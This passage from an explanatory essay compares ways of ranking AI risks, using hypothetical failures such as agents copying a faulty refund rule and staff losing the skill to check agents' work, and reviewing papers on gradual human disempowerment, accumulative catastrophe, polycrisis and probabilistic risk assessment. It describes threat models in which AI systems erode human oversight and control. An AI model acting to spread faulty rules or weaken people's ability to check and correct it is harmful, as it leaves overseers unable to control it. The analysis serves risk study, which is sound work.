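A typical response time isn't enough, either. Suppose staff usually stop B within 12 hours but need 36 hours at a weekend, and one in ten B failures starts at a weekend. By 36 hours B has reached its $1 billion maximum, so the expected loss is about $5.3 million, slightly more than A's. Using the average response time of 14.4 hours would give only $0.7 million, because most of the expected loss comes from the rare slow responses. Slow weekend responses are a realistic worry, since the July attack on Hugging Face ran mostly over a weekend.

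C's first place is more secure. If it took two years to double instead of one, its expected loss would still be $34 million. It would fall below B only if the company restored its checks within about two years and nine months. But C's numbers are the least reliable of the four, because the company would need years of records to learn how fast its staff lose the habit of checking, while a drill could show how fast agents copy a harmless rule.

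### Could the worst harm be slow?

C illustrates the main objection to ranking failures by speed, which is that the most serious harm from AI may take years to build up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to a whole society, with people permanently losing influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

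Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, payments for labour come to about 60% of the economy and consumer spending to about 70%. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or satisfied. The paper compares this with rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people.

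Several reinforcing loops could drive the change. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they invest less in learning it, which leaves fewer skilled workers and more reason to use AI. AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and favorable laws make them wealthier. Government support for everyone who has lost work to AI is a sensible remedy, but it may backfire by giving the government economic power over the people who are supposed to control the government.

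The response time could be long because the usual warning signs would be missing. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might grow quickly and public services might improve while people lost influence. They suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. Repeated measurements could eventually give a rough doubling time. But Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are, so there is no basis yet for a figure like C's seven years.

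Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

The formula for expected loss doesn't fit this pattern well, because vulnerability grows rather than damage. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each year of a major computer failure, which would cost $100 million while staff can still do the agents' work by hand and $5 billion once they have lost the skills to do it. Losing those skills costs nothing on an ordinary day, yet it raises the expected yearly loss from $10 million to $500 million. An assessor who rates each failure separately could easily miss this, because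 all the damage appears under "computer failure".

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument about several harms at once. In a polycrisis, harms such as disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales concentrates on one way this could happen, which is that some harms leave society less able to deal with the others:

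- Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Dealing with one set of harms uses up people and money, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Wealthy people can protect themselves from many of the effects, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

For the four failures, all of these lengthen the response time. If the company normally stopped B in 12 hours but needed 24 because its staff were busy with other AI failures, B's expected loss would rise from $0.32 million to $20 million. B's place in the ranking therefore depends on what else is going wrong, but a ranking that treats failures as independent keeps it fixed. Such a ranking also doesn't count the extra harm toward the other failures that caused it.

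Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. Bales acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other accidents. So the argument is a good reason to look for interactions, but it doesn't include an estimate of how large they are or whether they increase or reduce harm overall.

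### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but, in Jedlička's view, omit damping feedback that would slow the process. Jedlička thinks people still decide whether to use what a technology makes possible, and that they would notice what was happening, organise and fight over it, as they have with earlier technologies.

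That criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and checks between institutions, but they think AI would weaken all of these. Kasirzadeh's sketch of an accumulative catastrophe includes temporary recoveries. Still, neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and C's place in the ranking depends on it. If customer complaints forced the company to restore its checks once losses reached $50 million, C's expected loss would be $15 million and C would drop below B.

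Jedlička also points out that people act on their expectations, which can speed up escalation. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social conflict before the technology arrives. If so, an assessor can't assume a process will stay slow just because it has been slow for years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a test for how bad a slow loss of control is. Handing decisions to AI disempowers people permanently only when they have no realistic way left to regain their influence. For C, the company could ask how long it would take to train enough people to check the agents' work again. If it would take three months, C is damaging but recoverable. If the last people who understood the work have retired, C is much worse, even if losses so far are the same.

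### Why speed and feedback need separate entries

These accounts of slow harm are a strong case against ranking by speed, but not against counting feedback, since they rely on it. If C's losses grew by a steady $10 million a year, they would reach $80 million after seven years, and the expected loss would be $24 million. Because they double every year instead, the expected loss is $384 million. In the first year, the total rises from $10 million to $20 million either way.

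A single rating for "escalation" would hide the difference between a failure that strikes suddenly and one that feeds on itself. Suppose an assessor rates each failure from 1 to 3 for suddenness and for strength of feedback, then averages the two ratings. A is sudden but has no feedback, so it gets 3 and 1. C is gradual but feeds on itself, so it gets 1 and 3. Both average 2, although A needs a second signature on large payments and C needs years of monitoring.

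Bales notes that loops are especially worrying when the added harm shrinks slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next, which means that the loop gain is close to or above 1. This can happen whether a round takes a minute or a year. Recording the gain and the doubling time in separate columns of a register would keep C visible without overstating how urgent it is today.

### An extra rating, a screening question or a model

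A company could put speed and feedback to use by adding another 1-to-3 rating to its existing ones. Suppose it numbers the matrix bands from 1 to 3 and multiplies them by a speed rating, which is 3 if a failure doubles within a day, 2 if it doubles within a month, and 1 otherwise. The last column doubles the score of any failure that feeds on itself:

| | Expected loss | Score using first loss | Score using final loss | Final-loss score with feedback |
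|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $5m | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | $20m | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| **C** | $384m | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| **D** | $0.1m | 9 | 9 | 18 |

D comes first or joint first every time because its high ratings for likelihood and speed offset its low rating for harm. Including feedback moves C above A, but it also means B's growth is counted three times, in its final loss, its speed and its feedback. Better-chosen scales might reduce these problems, but the arithmetic would still have the fault that Cox and others found in multiplying ordinal ratings.

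The company could also use a screening question, such as whether a failure might cost more than $100 million if nobody stopped it. The answer would be yes for B and C and no for A and D, so the company would study B and C more closely and assess A and D with its ordinary matrix. This is less work for the assessor, who needs only the maximum loss. That is often easier to estimate than a doubling time because it may follow from the number of customers or a spending limit.

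Which failures pass a screen depends on the question used. If the question were whether a failure doubles within a day, B and D would pass, but C, the most harmful of the four, would not. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, nearly every failure might pass the $100 million question, which would leave the company with almost as many failures to rank as before. A screen also can't show whether B or C should rank higher.

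A quantitative model can compare the failures and show how uncertain the comparison is. Suppose the company thinks B's doubling time is between 1.5 and 3 hours, and C's is between one and three years. B's expected loss then ranges from $1.3 million to $50 million, and C's from $15 million to $384 million. D is always last and C always ranks above A, but B could be first, second or third. The company can see that it should measure B's doubling time next, which a list with B in second place would not show.

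*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can also create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number. The dollar figures for C are easy to misread in this way because they look as reliable as the figures for a mistaken payment.

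### How probabilistic risk assessment handles spread

Probabilistic risk assessment is the most developed way of building such a model. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a reactor's core will be damaged. Analysts break an accident into a sequence of steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances together. B's 5% might be the product of a 50% chance that an agent adopts a faulty refund rule this year, a 50% chance that other agents then copy it, and a 20% chance that the company's automatic checks miss it.

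The words "given the ones before it" matter because safeguards with a shared weakness, such as two checkers that run on the same model, can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. According to Touzet and colleagues, published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors review a system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access. They trace paths forward from these to possible harms, and backward from harms to what would have to go wrong. For each path, they estimate how likely and how severe the final outcome would be, including any amplification along the way.

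To describe how harm spreads, assessors can choose from a list of "propagation operators", which are named mechanisms. One example concerns an AI system that makes slightly biased medical diagnoses:

- **Accrual:** small harms add up as more patients use the system.
- **Correlation:** other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same patients do badly everywhere.
- **Entrainment:** doctors adapt the way they work to the system, which makes the bias harder to remove.

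The list is useful because it separates mechanisms that need different remedies. Correlation is close to a common cause, and a hospital could reduce it by using a different model. Entrainment is closer to C, and the remedy would be to keep doctors in practice.

However, the operators are optional and have no formula. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to estimate most effects on society by structured expert judgement, because measurements are rarely available. They leave network models, which could represent feedback loops, to future work. An assessor would therefore have to work out B's growth from $0.1 million to $410 million separately and enter the result as a severity.

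The estimates then go into a matrix with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, which combine into ten levels of risk. This matrix is better than most, since the likelihood bands cover whole orders of magnitude and the severity levels have concrete definitions. But its 54 cells share ten ratings, so ties are common. The top likelihood level runs from even odds to one in ten, so A, C and D would all fall in it.

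How a slow failure ranks also depends on the period the assessment covers. If the company looked one year ahead, C would have doubled only once, to $20 million, and its expected loss would be $6 million, less than a third of B's. Assessors using the workbook must state the period, so readers can at least see the choice. Catching failures like C requires a period of several years, but estimates for AI that far ahead are much less reliable.

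When several paths start from the same group of abilities, the summary shows only the highest risk level among them. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the workbook also uses the highest estimate. These rules make severe risks harder to overlook, as intended. But they bias the ranking, because a group with thirty paths has more chances of a high estimate than a group with three. They also count ten separate paths at the same level as one.

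### What does it cost?

Wisakanto and colleagues say that an assessment takes substantial technical and organisational resources, which may be prohibitive for a small organisation or an urgent decision. They give no figures in hours or dollars. The fuller versions take time partly because they ask assessors to consider how pairs of features interact, and 20 features make 190 pairs. Each path also needs a written record of the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result depends on them.

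The workbook has shorter versions that cover broad groups of features and leave out interactions and propagation. They are a reasonable compromise for most purposes, but a company that uses one to save time skips the parts that would reveal a failure like B.

Narrower models may be a better use of effort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes nine models that cover only cyberattacks. Their builders chose representative attacks, divided each into steps, estimated the harm without AI, and used test results and other indicators to judge how AI would change each step. A company could do something similar for the few failures that pass a screening question, instead of working through 190 pairs.

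### Do the rankings get better?

There is little direct evidence so far. Wisakanto and colleagues report that expert reviewers liked how the workbook breaks complicated scenarios into steps and records uncertainty, and that they asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates. These comments show that specialists find the method sensible, but not that its rankings match the harm that follows. Wisakanto and colleagues call for checking predictions against past events, and describe validation as a significant hurdle for events that have never happened.

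*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls risk modelling for advanced AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical fields. It says researchers have not agreed on how to capture the connections between risks. A model would have to capture those connections for B's or C's place in the ranking to mean much.

Touzet and colleagues are more optimistic about modelling in general. They credit it with part of the large safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and say it has reduced risks in finance and insurance. That seems plausible, but those industries also adopted many other safety measures and have far more data than AI developers do. Their record supports careful modelling as a whole, but it can't show that adding speed or feedback to a model improves the resulting ranking.

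The closest thing to a real test comes from power grids. By estimating how failures spread, Ren and Dobson could predict large cascades from one year of records instead of nine. But they were estimating the size of one kind of failure on one grid, which is easier than ranking failures as different as a mistaken payment and a gradual loss of skill.

Testing a ranking against later harm is also hard, because a good ranking helps the company prevent some of that harm. If the company puts B first and fixes it, B never causes any damage and the ranking looks like a false alarm, whereas the mistake is obvious if the company puts B last and B happens. Over time, the record would make careful rankings look worse than they were.

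The company could test the inputs instead. Before a drill, it could ask assessors to predict how many agents will copy a harmless rule within a day and how long staff will take to find it, then compare the predictions with what happens. The drill would take days rather than years, and it would work for B and probably for D. For C, the company could have agents make deliberate mistakes every few months and count how many the staff catch, but it would still have to wait years to learn whether the trend continued.
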